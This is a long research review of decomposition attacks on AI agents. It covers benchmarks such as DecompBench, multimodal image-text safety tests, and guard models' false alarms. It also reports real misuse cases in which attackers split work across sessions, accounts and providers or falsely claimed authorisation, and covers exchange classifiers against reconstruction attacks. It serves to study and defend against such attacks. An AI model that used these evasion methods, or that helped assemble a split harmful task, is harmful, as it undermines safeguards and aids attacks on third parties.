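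The number of pieces may also matter. When Li and colleagues spread the same 70 tasks over 5 to 10 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of them as the conversations got longer. DecompBench shows no consistent trend, but its longer and shorter sequences come from different tasks, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

Li and colleagues also built a defence, ToolShield, that needs no retraining. Before an agent uses a new tool, it reads the tool's documentation and writes test cases in which someone misuses the tool, alone or together with other tools. It runs these cases in an isolated environment and condenses the results into short safety lessons. The lessons then go into the agent's prompt whenever it uses the tool. Each lesson cost between $0.16 and $1.06 to produce, depending on the model.

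ToolShield lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 30 percentage points on average, and from 72% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LlamaFirewall, an existing set of filters for prompts and actions, lowered it by only 3 points. ToolShield worked less well when its lessons were written from the documentation alone, without the test runs. Its benefit also depends heavily on the model. On a sample of 100 tasks, ToolShield lowered the attack success rate from 88% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 81% to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

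ToolShield seems to hinder honest users little. With it in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks, and the share it completed fell only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.1%. Zero refusals in 170 tasks could still mean a true refusal rate of nearly 2%, which would annoy many people on a large service. Li and colleagues also looked for harmless edge cases that the lessons might wrongly block, and found no false alarms.

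ToolShield would probably be less effective in a test like DecompBench. Its lessons can help an agent recognise where a series of steps is heading, but an agent whose history has been cleared can't see the earlier steps. To stop a split task there, the lessons would have to make the agent suspicious of a single routine request.

### Should an agent refuse a harmless fragment?

Agents may not need to be suspicious of such requests. If a client asks a freelance bookkeeper to condense a spreadsheet into one page, the bookkeeper has no reason to decline, and few people would blame the bookkeeper if the page were later used in a fraud. The same applies to an agent. Kothamasu and colleagues made it a design rule that each fragment should be harmless in isolation. By that standard, an agent that sees only the fragment is wrong to refuse it, and a low refusal rate on split tasks is correct behaviour.

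This also makes the higher refusal rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 hard to interpret. The two models may have responded to the few fragments that showed signs of harm, or they may refuse more often for all users. Testing them on matching harmless tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Refusing fragments would also affect many innocent people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* used 91 harmful tasks that need 365 pieces of functionality, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, about 31 per piece. A model that refuses a piece to the attacker must also refuse it to the harmless users, because both are asking for the same thing. Russinovich and colleagues also warn that indiscriminately tightening request filters would block much legitimate technical help.

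Occasional random refusals would do little to stop an attacker who can retry, even though the attacker needs every piece. If an agent refused one request in ten at random, it would interrupt 47% of six-part tasks. But an attacker who could repeat each refused request once would complete 94% of the tasks, while honest users would still have one request in ten refused. In the experiments in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, retries likewise removed whatever advantage a defence had at a tolerable rate of false blocks.

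The bookkeeper's excuse has limits, because an agent often learns more from files and tool results than the request tells it. The payroll agent, for example, has a reason to pause on Wednesday if it opens the attachment and finds salaries. Instead of refusing, it could ask someone with authority over the data to confirm the recipient, which would delay an honest clerk by a minute. The guard models in DecompBench were given only the wording of each fragment, so their verdicts don't show whether the agents came across warning signs while they worked.

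The excuse is even weaker when the whole sequence is in one conversation. A bookkeeper who has carried out every step of a fraud can't defend it by saying the last step was innocent. In MT-AgentRisk, the agents could see the earlier turns and often carried on anyway. ToolShield reduced these failures without retraining, so at least some of the models could already recognise the danger, and it is fair to count their failure to do so against them.

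A defence should therefore sit where the pieces come together. Within one conversation, that can be the agent itself or a monitor that reads the full exchange. Once the history is cleared, the defence has to rely on something that outlasts the session, such as the provider's records of its users or the systems the agent works on. In DecompBench, fixed rules could confirm most of the harmful results by inspecting the simulated company after the run. But those rules were written for a known attack, and a real company wouldn't know which changed row to look for. It could more easily decide beforehand which records, such as audit logs, no agent may change without approval.

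*A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, presents DecompBench as a tool for developers. The most useful test for them would cover a complete product, with its monitors and access rules switched on. Ranking bare models by refusal rate would reward developers for making their agents refuse ordinary office work.

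## Experiments on harm that only an image and a text together reveal

In DecompBench, the agent received the pieces of a harmful task one at a time, with its history cleared in between. When a picture and a sentence arrive in the same message, a model that takes in both has all the pieces at once, so a lack of memory can't explain why it overlooks the harm.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rooftop photo with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". An image filter detects a building and a text filter detects idle curiosity, but someone who sees both will worry that the writer is thinking of suicide. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) has a milder example, in which the compliment "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when it appears over a picture of a skunk.

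If a system scores images and text with separate filters and flags a message when the two scores add up to a threshold or more, it will either miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one. The rooftop image is harmful with the remark about falling, and the skunk image is harmful with the compliment. If the system flags both messages, their four scores must total at least twice the threshold. Swapping the captions makes both messages harmless but doesn't change the total, so at least one of them must still reach the threshold.

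A joint model can avoid this problem because it processes the picture and the words together before classifying them. It can learn that the compliment is an insult next to a skunk and harmless elsewhere.

### Harmless look-alikes

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers combine the two media. For each hateful meme, annotators tried to find a "benign confounder", a minimal change to the picture or the caption that makes the meme harmless, such as replacing a skunk with roses. A classifier that has learned to flag the caption alone will then be wrong about the version with roses. Benign confounders make up 40% of the test set, and memes that are hateful only in combination make up another 40%.

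Random guessing would be 50% accurate on this test, and trained annotators were 84.7% accurate. Classifiers given only the picture reached about 53%, and one given only the caption reached 62.8%. Averaging the scores of a picture classifier and a caption classifier gave 63.2%, almost no improvement over the caption alone. The best joint model reached 69.5%, but another did no better than the caption classifier.

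A competition on the dataset drew 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). Since then, general-purpose assistants have become able to process pictures, and researchers have begun to test how they respond to such pairs as well as how they classify them. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) tested 15 models on 167 manually written cases. In each case, the picture and the question are harmless alone, but together they call for a warning or a refusal. GPT-4V, the best model, gave a safe response 53% of the time, and the median for the other models was 24%. Separate filters would have helped little, since the ones built into the GPT-4V and Gemini services rated about 95% of the inputs as safe.

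All 167 cases in this benchmark are dangerous, with none of the harmless look-alikes that made Hateful Memes hard to game, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The researchers also rated whether each answer was useful, and found that GPT-4V often refused without offering helpful advice.

### Current models

MSSBench, a later benchmark, restores the look-alikes by pairing each request with one safe and one unsafe photo. A user might ask for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains and attach a picture taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 1,200 of these cases and counted unusable answers as errors.

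| Judge | Unsafe cases judged correctly | Safe cases misjudged | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.5% | 5.7% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 79.3% | 15.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2% | 3.5% | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64.2% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5% | 15.2% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
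| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 18.2% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Image-size rule | 71.7% | 7.0% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The last row shows a simple rule rather than a model. The rule calls a photo unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat it. It works because the benchmark's creators took the safe photos from one collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where pictures tend to be larger. On a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching sizes, the rule does no better than guessing, while the models' scores change little, so the models were apparently judging the scenes. But a small classifier trained on the original photos could easily have learned to detect large images instead of unsafe scenes.

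The best model is now good at this task, at least when someone asks it directly whether a scene is safe. Most of the others still miss between a fifth and a half of the dangerous cases.

### Judging each half and then the pair

A model could score low on pairs simply because it is poor at recognising what images show. To check this, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple built VLSU, a set of 8,187 pairs of real photos and written queries. People labelled each photo, each query and each pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that touches on a harmful subject for an educational or informative purpose. Of the 27 possible combinations of labels, 17 occur in the data.

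Models chose the right label about 90% of the time when the photo, the query and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% of the time when only the pair was unsafe. Random guessing among three labels would give 33%, so some models did worse than chance on the cases that matter for split tasks.

In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the photo and the query correctly. The paper presents this as evidence that models can't combine what they have understood. That is probably right for many of these cases, but a correct label doesn't prove that the model noticed the important detail. A model can correctly label the rooftop photo safe without registering that the photographer is standing at the edge. Because the 34% is a share of errors, it would amount to roughly 12% of all pairs for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was wrong on about 35% of them.

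Asking models to describe the photo, summarise the query and then assess the two together raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 46 to 54, but made almost no difference to the stronger Gemini models. The F1 score combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The best score with this method was 64, compared with 91 for the human annotators. The human score is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label.

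Palaskar and colleagues also examined refusals. Told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs but also 62% of borderline ones, most of which deserved an answer. Told to be helpful, it refused only 10% of borderline pairs but also only 54% of unsafe ones, so the instruction mainly changed how often the model refused pairs of either kind.

### The same request in different surroundings

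*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from requests that are already harmful and measures how their presentation affects a model's answer. It combines 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, either as ordinary text or as words inside an image. This gives 16,320 test cases for each of 16 models.

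Models gave substantial help in between 2% of cases (GPT-5) and 78% (GLM-4.6V), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9%. GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own, so its lowest rate calls for some caution. Framing had the largest effect of the three factors, with more than 40 percentage points between the most and least successful framings.

How much a picture increased the models' willingness to help depended on what it showed. Without a picture, models helped with 35% of requests. A blank or irrelevant picture raised that rate by at most about 2 percentage points, while pictures related to the request raised it by 8 to 13. The paper suggests that some of the related pictures made the request look legitimate.

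Instructions inside images succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary text. Misreading explains little of this difference. Models misunderstood about 4% of the instructions in images, and excluding misunderstood cases from both groups gives rates of 42% and 51%. The difference varied widely between models. Using an image instead of text changed the success rate by 50 points for one small open model and by less than 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

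### Guard models and false alarms

Many guard models read only text, so they can miss harmful requests written in images. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 harmful requests when they arrived as text and none when the words were in an image. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both, blocked 99 either way. The text-only guard's failure was easy to overlook because the model behind it refused 91 of the 100 requests in images by itself.

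Guards that can read images vary widely in quality. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing multimodal guards on seven tasks. Their average F1 scores ranged from 29 for Llama Guard 3 Vision to 76 for the smaller version of GuardReasoner-VL. The paper's new guard scored 80. Its training labels came partly from three older guards, which often disagreed about the same request.

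F1 scores are a poor measure of how a guard would treat ordinary users. On a test set that is 90% harmful, a guard that flags everything has an F1 score of 95. False-positive rates are more informative, and some are high. *Omni-UBench* (2026) gave guards harmless requests worded like known attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a guard, flagged 37% of them and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%, with errors especially common on text paired with visuals. A guard that reacts to wording in this way would be a nuisance to honest users and could still miss a split task whose wording is innocent.

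Sound can also carry part of a message. A guard that reads only a transcript misses the tone of voice and background noise, either of which could change what the words mean. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compares guards on text, images, audio, video and combinations of them, and counts false alarms on 550 harmless inputs. Counting false alarms is sensible, but with so few inputs, even a guard that raised none could have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

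### Perception, combination or training?

Poor perception is part of the explanation. In about two thirds of the VLSU errors, the model had mislabelled the photo, the query or both. GPT-4o had mislabelled both in 41% of its errors. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, score image recognition separately from safety judgment because a model that can't recognise an object needs a different remedy from one that recognises it but misjudges its relevance to safety.

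Models can also fail to combine the image and text, often because the text dominates. In VLSU, models' verdicts on image-text pairs agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text alone than with those on the image alone. Models can do well on some benchmarks by relying on the text. Barrios and Barrios found that a model that never saw the images in HoliSafe could still separate safe from unsafe cases with an AUC of 0.91, so a high score on that benchmark is little evidence that a model understands images.

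*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* attributes the weakness of open models to their safety training, arguing that developers usually align only the language part. The evidence is that the three best models in the test were closed, but closed models differ from open ones in many other ways. The MMJailBench results also count against a simple version of this explanation. If safety training on text didn't transfer to images at all, the same harmful instructions should succeed more often in images than in text, but on average they succeeded less often.

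Changing the training is a more direct test. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) keeps the question fixed and varies the picture, so that the correct response depends on what the picture shows. Training on such sets improved the recognition of cross-modal risks in three kinds of model, as well as the balance between safety and needless refusals. At least part of the problem can therefore be fixed without improving the models' visual perception.

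Barrios and Barrios also tested 14 small open models, which they could examine more closely than the commercial ones. In the train example, Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of danger at 8.5% for the photo from above the yard and 26.9% for the one from the track. It rated the track photo as more dangerous, but both figures were below 50%, so it labelled both scenes safe. For the two models that best ranked scenes by danger, a better threshold would close roughly a third to a half of the gap between ranking and labelling.

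Even a correct label didn't ensure a warning. When the researchers put the bare questions to these two models, Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55% of the unsafe cases and 45% of the safe ones, and the other model did so in about a quarter of both, although their internal scores had ranked more than nine in ten of the pairs correctly. For models like these, much of the failure comes after the model has perceived the image and text and combined them, when it has to use the result in its answer. Training is the natural place to fix that, since an ordinary question about camera settings doesn't include a request for a safety assessment.

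A model can also ask the user for clarification. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models to do this when a picture and a request could be dangerous together. On one benchmark, 80% of the responses were safe, compared with 67% under an earlier training method. Asking should work well for the photographer on the track, who would probably welcome the question, but less well for an attacker who is prepared to lie.

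### From single prompts to agents

Nearly all these results come from tests with one picture and one short message. An agent at work may read hundreds of screenshots and documents in a run, and the picture that gives a sentence its meaning may have appeared forty steps earlier, so the single-prompt scores probably overstate how often the connection would be noticed. Long contexts can also change how a model behaves. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful examples earlier in the context make a harmful answer to a later request more likely, and that more examples strengthen the effect.

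The household scenes in MSSBench are somewhat closer to agent work, because they test models as planners for a simulated robot. On 150 pairs of scenes with identical instructions, all 14 small models scored near chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.60. Larger models may well do better, and simulated rooms look different from the screens that office agents read.

In other respects, an agent has an advantage over a chatbot because it can open a file, look at a page again or check a record before it acts. If the payroll clerk's summary arrives as a scanned page, the agent can consider the salaries in the image together with the outside address in the request, and look up whether the recipient is on an approved list. It should check the list even if the scan has a manager's signature, because the results on relevant pictures suggest that models give too much weight to images that make a request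 look proper.

A monitor can make the same comparison only if it receives the images. A monitor that reads only a text log of the run would see an attachment and an address, but not the salaries. Giving it the screenshots would help only when the image and the sentence appear in the same session.

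## Recorded cases of misuse spread over many requests

In the best-documented cases of real misuse, attackers divided their work among sessions, accounts and AI companies. Some used one model for text and another for images, but none of these cases depended on a picture and a sentence that were harmful only together. The main sources are threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they found and stopped. A smaller amount of evidence comes from logs that attackers left exposed.

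### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

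The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the software kept track of the whole attack. The operators also posed as employees of security companies who were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

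The false story gave an innocent explanation for requests that would have looked suspicious even after the task was split. Trying a password on someone else's server, for example, is suspicious unless the person asking has permission. Security testers have that permission, and their requests look much like an intruder's.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists splitting the work into discrete tasks as one of the ways the operators got past Claude's safeguards. The false identity is better evidence of bad faith than the splitting, because anyone using agents to probe 30 networks would divide the work, if only to run several agents at once.

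According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The company doesn't name the signal, but the traffic was unusual. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out. A monitor can measure both without understanding any single request. An attacker could slow down to avoid notice, but would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

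Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unknown how long it ran before the company noticed. MITRE dates the campaign to September 2025, which would mean it ran undetected for about two weeks at most, but September may only be the month of discovery. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

### Fraudulent job applications and the Las Vegas explosion

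Some harmful projects consist of many small requests even though nobody planned to split them up. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for what looked like fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs. The behaviour matched schemes that others had publicly linked to North Korea, though OpenAI couldn't determine where the people behind the accounts were.

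OpenAI distinguished two kinds of user. A core group automated CV writing and drafted advertisements to recruit helpers, including people in the United States to receive company laptops. Apparent contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications, answer interview questions and write to the core group about their pay. The work therefore spanned several accounts, and part of it took place outside ChatGPT.

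Most of these requests would be ordinary from an honest applicant. A few were suspicious by themselves, such as questions about making a company laptop appear to be in another country. OpenAI describes a division of labour and doesn't suggest that the group split its requests to deceive a monitor.

OpenAI doesn't say what first led it to the accounts or how long they had been active. It says the group's use of AI at every step increased its exposure, because investigators could follow the whole process. The investigators also knew what to look for, since an earlier OpenAI case study with the same title, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), had described a similar set of accounts in February.

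On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, having shot himself moments before. Police announced a week later that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. He had asked about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law, and a hobby shooter might ask any one of those questions. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

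Investigators learned of his questions only after the explosion. The police did not suggest that he had split them up to mislead the chatbot, and people often plan by asking about one thing at a time. A monitor that read all his questions together might have detected a pattern, but it would also have had to distinguish him from the many people who ask about guns and fireworks for harmless reasons.

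### Splitting across sessions, accounts and companies in 2026

Some more recent cases are clearer examples of deliberate splitting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian actor used free accounts under 16 separate organisations to build surveillance software and false login pages. Claude refused nine in ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the projects into harmless-looking web development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

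DecompBench showed a similar gap between whole and split tasks. The comparison can't go further, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. According to Anthropic, the group divided the work among sessions so that none revealed the full intent. It also ran several instances of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. An honest software team might use the same roles to organise a large job, but splitting the work across sessions to hide the software's purpose was evasion. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to ask Claude why.

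A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Rotation helped him avoid usage limits and detection, but the program that sent the requests had "fake_news" in its name, so a monitor that read any one batch carefully could have recognised the purpose.

Stolen accounts are a harder problem. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations using only stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to reach Claude. The attacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended with that of their rightful owners, which diluted the harmful requests with real customers' work. This also undermines a monitor that keeps a history for each account, because the history then mixes the attacker's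 requests with the owner's and suspicion falls on the owner.

In another case, by contrast, more than a dozen unrelated customers of an unauthorised reseller shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that treated the account as one person could combine their requests into a project that none of them was pursuing.

*AI companies.* OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform for life scientists that switched between models automatically. It served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and its developers used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the arrangement meant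 that Anthropic received mainly the parts of a project that Claude would help with, such as editing, and another company received the rest.

A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps also used several companies' models. Claude wrote the messages of invented people, a second model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third produced profile pictures. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people in conversation with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. The scheme was fraudulent because the studio advertised the people as real, but the advertisement did not appear in any conversation. A monitor that linked every conversation would have discovered the scale of the scheme, but would still have needed to look at the apps to see the fraud.

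Anthropic describes the separate requests in a Russian procurement case as "individually mundane". A manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing department might. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that read one of the briefings would have needed very little other evidence to recognise the purpose of the requests.

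Google has reported less about splitting. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarises the Google threat team's findings for the second quarter of 2026. These include the growing scale of criminal use and the first known case of criminals exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with a tool that Google believes AI helped to develop.

### Logs from attackers' machines

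A provider's threat report describes only what reached that provider. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, instead examines prompt logs from machines on which attackers had run Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs it contains. It gives totals only for individual cases, which consisted of five, 64 and two sessions. It also doesn't count how often attackers split their tasks. It lists splitting across sessions and files as one of several effective methods, and reports that a plain claim of permission was enough "most of the time". *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasises splitting in its headline,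 but the logs contain at least as much evidence that attackers succeeded by falsely claiming permission.

One Chinese-speaking operator hardly needed to split the task. The operator described the work as a hacking contest, and an agent then took more than 4,200 actions against live services, including surveillance cameras, in two very long sessions. A monitor that read either session in full would have had plenty of evidence of misuse.

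The 64 sessions came from a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator who may have done some legitimate security testing. The model once refused to attack a working website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted an unsupported claim to own the site. The operator also acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the target but later had passwords tested against it, a contradiction visible only in the full record.

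Having the whole record doesn't guarantee good judgment. In the case with five sessions, a model helping to build a bulk email system warned that the plan was close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the recipients were his own former users. The address lists' names suggested otherwise, and elsewhere the operator described the lists as other companies' audiences. The model still accepted the claim and invented an innocent explanation for the names, so a longer memory would not have been enough.

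The clearest example of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human help, mainly against targets in Southeast Asia. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos considers this division the toolkit's main means of evasion and found little or no sign that the models objected. Dividing the work also made the attacks easier to automate.

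Some attackers carried information between sessions in files. A fraud operator stored a general claim of authorisation in an agent's memory to avoid repeating it. Anthropic found influence campaigns that reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Such files help attackers continue a long project across sessions, but defenders can also use them to link sessions that otherwise have little in common.

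### How the cases came to light

Companies rarely publish enough to establish how quickly they noticed a case.

| Case | Where the pieces were | What gave it away | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Sessions, agents and accounts | Sustained activity | Unknown |
| Job applications | Accounts and outside helpers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Las Vegas | Separate questions to ChatGPT | Police investigation | After the explosion |
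| Iranian surveillance tools | Sessions and accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yemeni missile software | Sessions and agents | Anthropic's weapons investigations | After a test launch |
| Russian drone software | Sessions | Anthropic's weapons investigations | At most about 3.5 months |
| Stolen API keys | Other customers' accounts | Unknown | The campaign lasted a month |
| Virus research platform | Resold accounts and a second AI company | A blocked grant application | Unknown |
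| Talos logs | Sessions, files and agents | Logs left exposed | Unknown |

The figure for the Russian drone software is an upper limit. The project began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to the end of August. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of what it sent was probably harmless.

In one group of intrusions that Anthropic investigated, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An overnight review of traces would come too late to stop that. Weapons development takes months, which leaves far more time for a slow investigation to be useful.

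Tips from outsiders sometimes supplied the missing information. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner. It found a campaign of false grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about people returning to OpenAI's services after a ban. Sharing names and technical traces in this way is one of the few remedies for work split between providers.

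Many attackers also described their whole project to the model at some point. The Russian purchasing manager did so in the briefings. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a covert campaign of social media comments whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review setting out how they ran it. OpenAI then found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched the review. Such a document shows investigators how the pieces of an operation fit together.

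The reports don't say how often these documents prompted an investigation and how often investigators found them later. The documents are still a good reason to look beyond the requests that seem most dangerous. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the company's approach as looking for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

Detection didn't always end the activity. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus research platform, the operator regained access within days. People behind a Philippine campaign of political comments tried several times to return to ChatGPT. A ban removes the account history that a monitor could have used, so a defender who can't recognise the same person under a new name has to start collecting evidence again.

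### Why the cases can't show how common splitting is

Threat reports include only the operations that somebody caught, so the more that splitting a task helps operations avoid detection, the less often it appears in the reports. Suppose 100 operations split their work and another 100 don't, and a company catches 10 of the first group and 60 of the second. Splitting would then appear in 10 of the 70 known cases, or 14%, although half of all the operations used it.

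The choice of which cases to publish may have the opposite effect, making splitting look more common than it is. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. A carefully divided missile project is more likely to qualify than a crude request that Claude refused. Nobody has measured either effect, so readers can't tell from the published cases whether splitting is rarer or more common than it appears.

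A larger collection of cases doesn't solve this problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies attacks from a year of Anthropic's investigations, but these too were all attacks that somebody had noticed. The bias can also carry over into research, since FragBench, a benchmark of split attacks, is based on threat reports.

The Talos logs have a different bias, since they come from attackers who were careless with their own machines, whether or not an AI company had noticed them. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the security firm OpenAnalysis similarly found more than 1,000 agent sessions on a compromised server. The attacker's tasks there also looked like authorised security testing. Because these logs don't depend on a provider's monitors, their agreement with Anthropic's account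 is fairly good evidence that false claims of permission are a common tactic. It is weaker evidence about careful attackers, who are likely to be missing from both collections.

AI companies also have reasons to present themselves well. WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it released its 2026 report, and a company in that position benefits from showing that it catches spies and weapons engineers. But Anthropic also published some unflattering details, including the weaker response to fragments and the operator who returned within days, which makes the account more credible.

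Outside evidence supports parts of Anthropic's account. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own report on a method of attacking hotel guests' devices that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian group using Claude. Such reports can confirm that an operation took place, but only Anthropic has the records of what the requests looked like and how Claude's safeguards responded.

Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that even this view would soon disappear, because attackers would run models on their own computers within a year. This has only partly happened. The attackers in the Talos study still relied mostly on commercial models, but one switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and the Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The most capable attackers may therefore be the first to disappear from threat reports.

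No company has published how often its users split harmful tasks, or what share of those attempts it catches. The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's biology investigations, in which the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. This gives some idea of how many innocent projects there are for each worrying one, but only within a group that Anthropic already had reason to examine.

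A company could estimate the rate of misuse by having people review the full histories of randomly chosen accounts. Because serious misuse is rare, the sample would have to be very large, and reviewers would read a lot of innocent customers' private material.

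## Tests of monitors that read one whole conversation

A provider can look for split tasks within a single conversation before it tries to link accounts or old records. Several attackers in the recorded cases left ample evidence in one long session. But many filters check the prompt and the answer separately instead of reading the whole session, and a task can be split between prompt and answer.

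### Reading the answer beside the question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that block an AI assistant from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version paired an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, with an output classifier, which read the assistant's answer as it was written but not the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so the input classifier sees the request only in pieces, and the assistant puts them together. In *output obfuscation*, the assistant answers in substitute wording that can be fully understood only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier never sees.

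Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks of this kind, it scored 49% and 32.3%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's remedy is an *exchange classifier*. It first judges the prompt alone. Then, as the model answers, it scores each new stretch of text together with the prompt and everything written so far, and it can stop the answer midway. A scattered request is often recognisable by then because the model has begun to reassemble it. Anthropic's existing input classifier could do this without special training. Running it this way takes about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, whose output filter was a smaller model.

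Anthropic tested both systems with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

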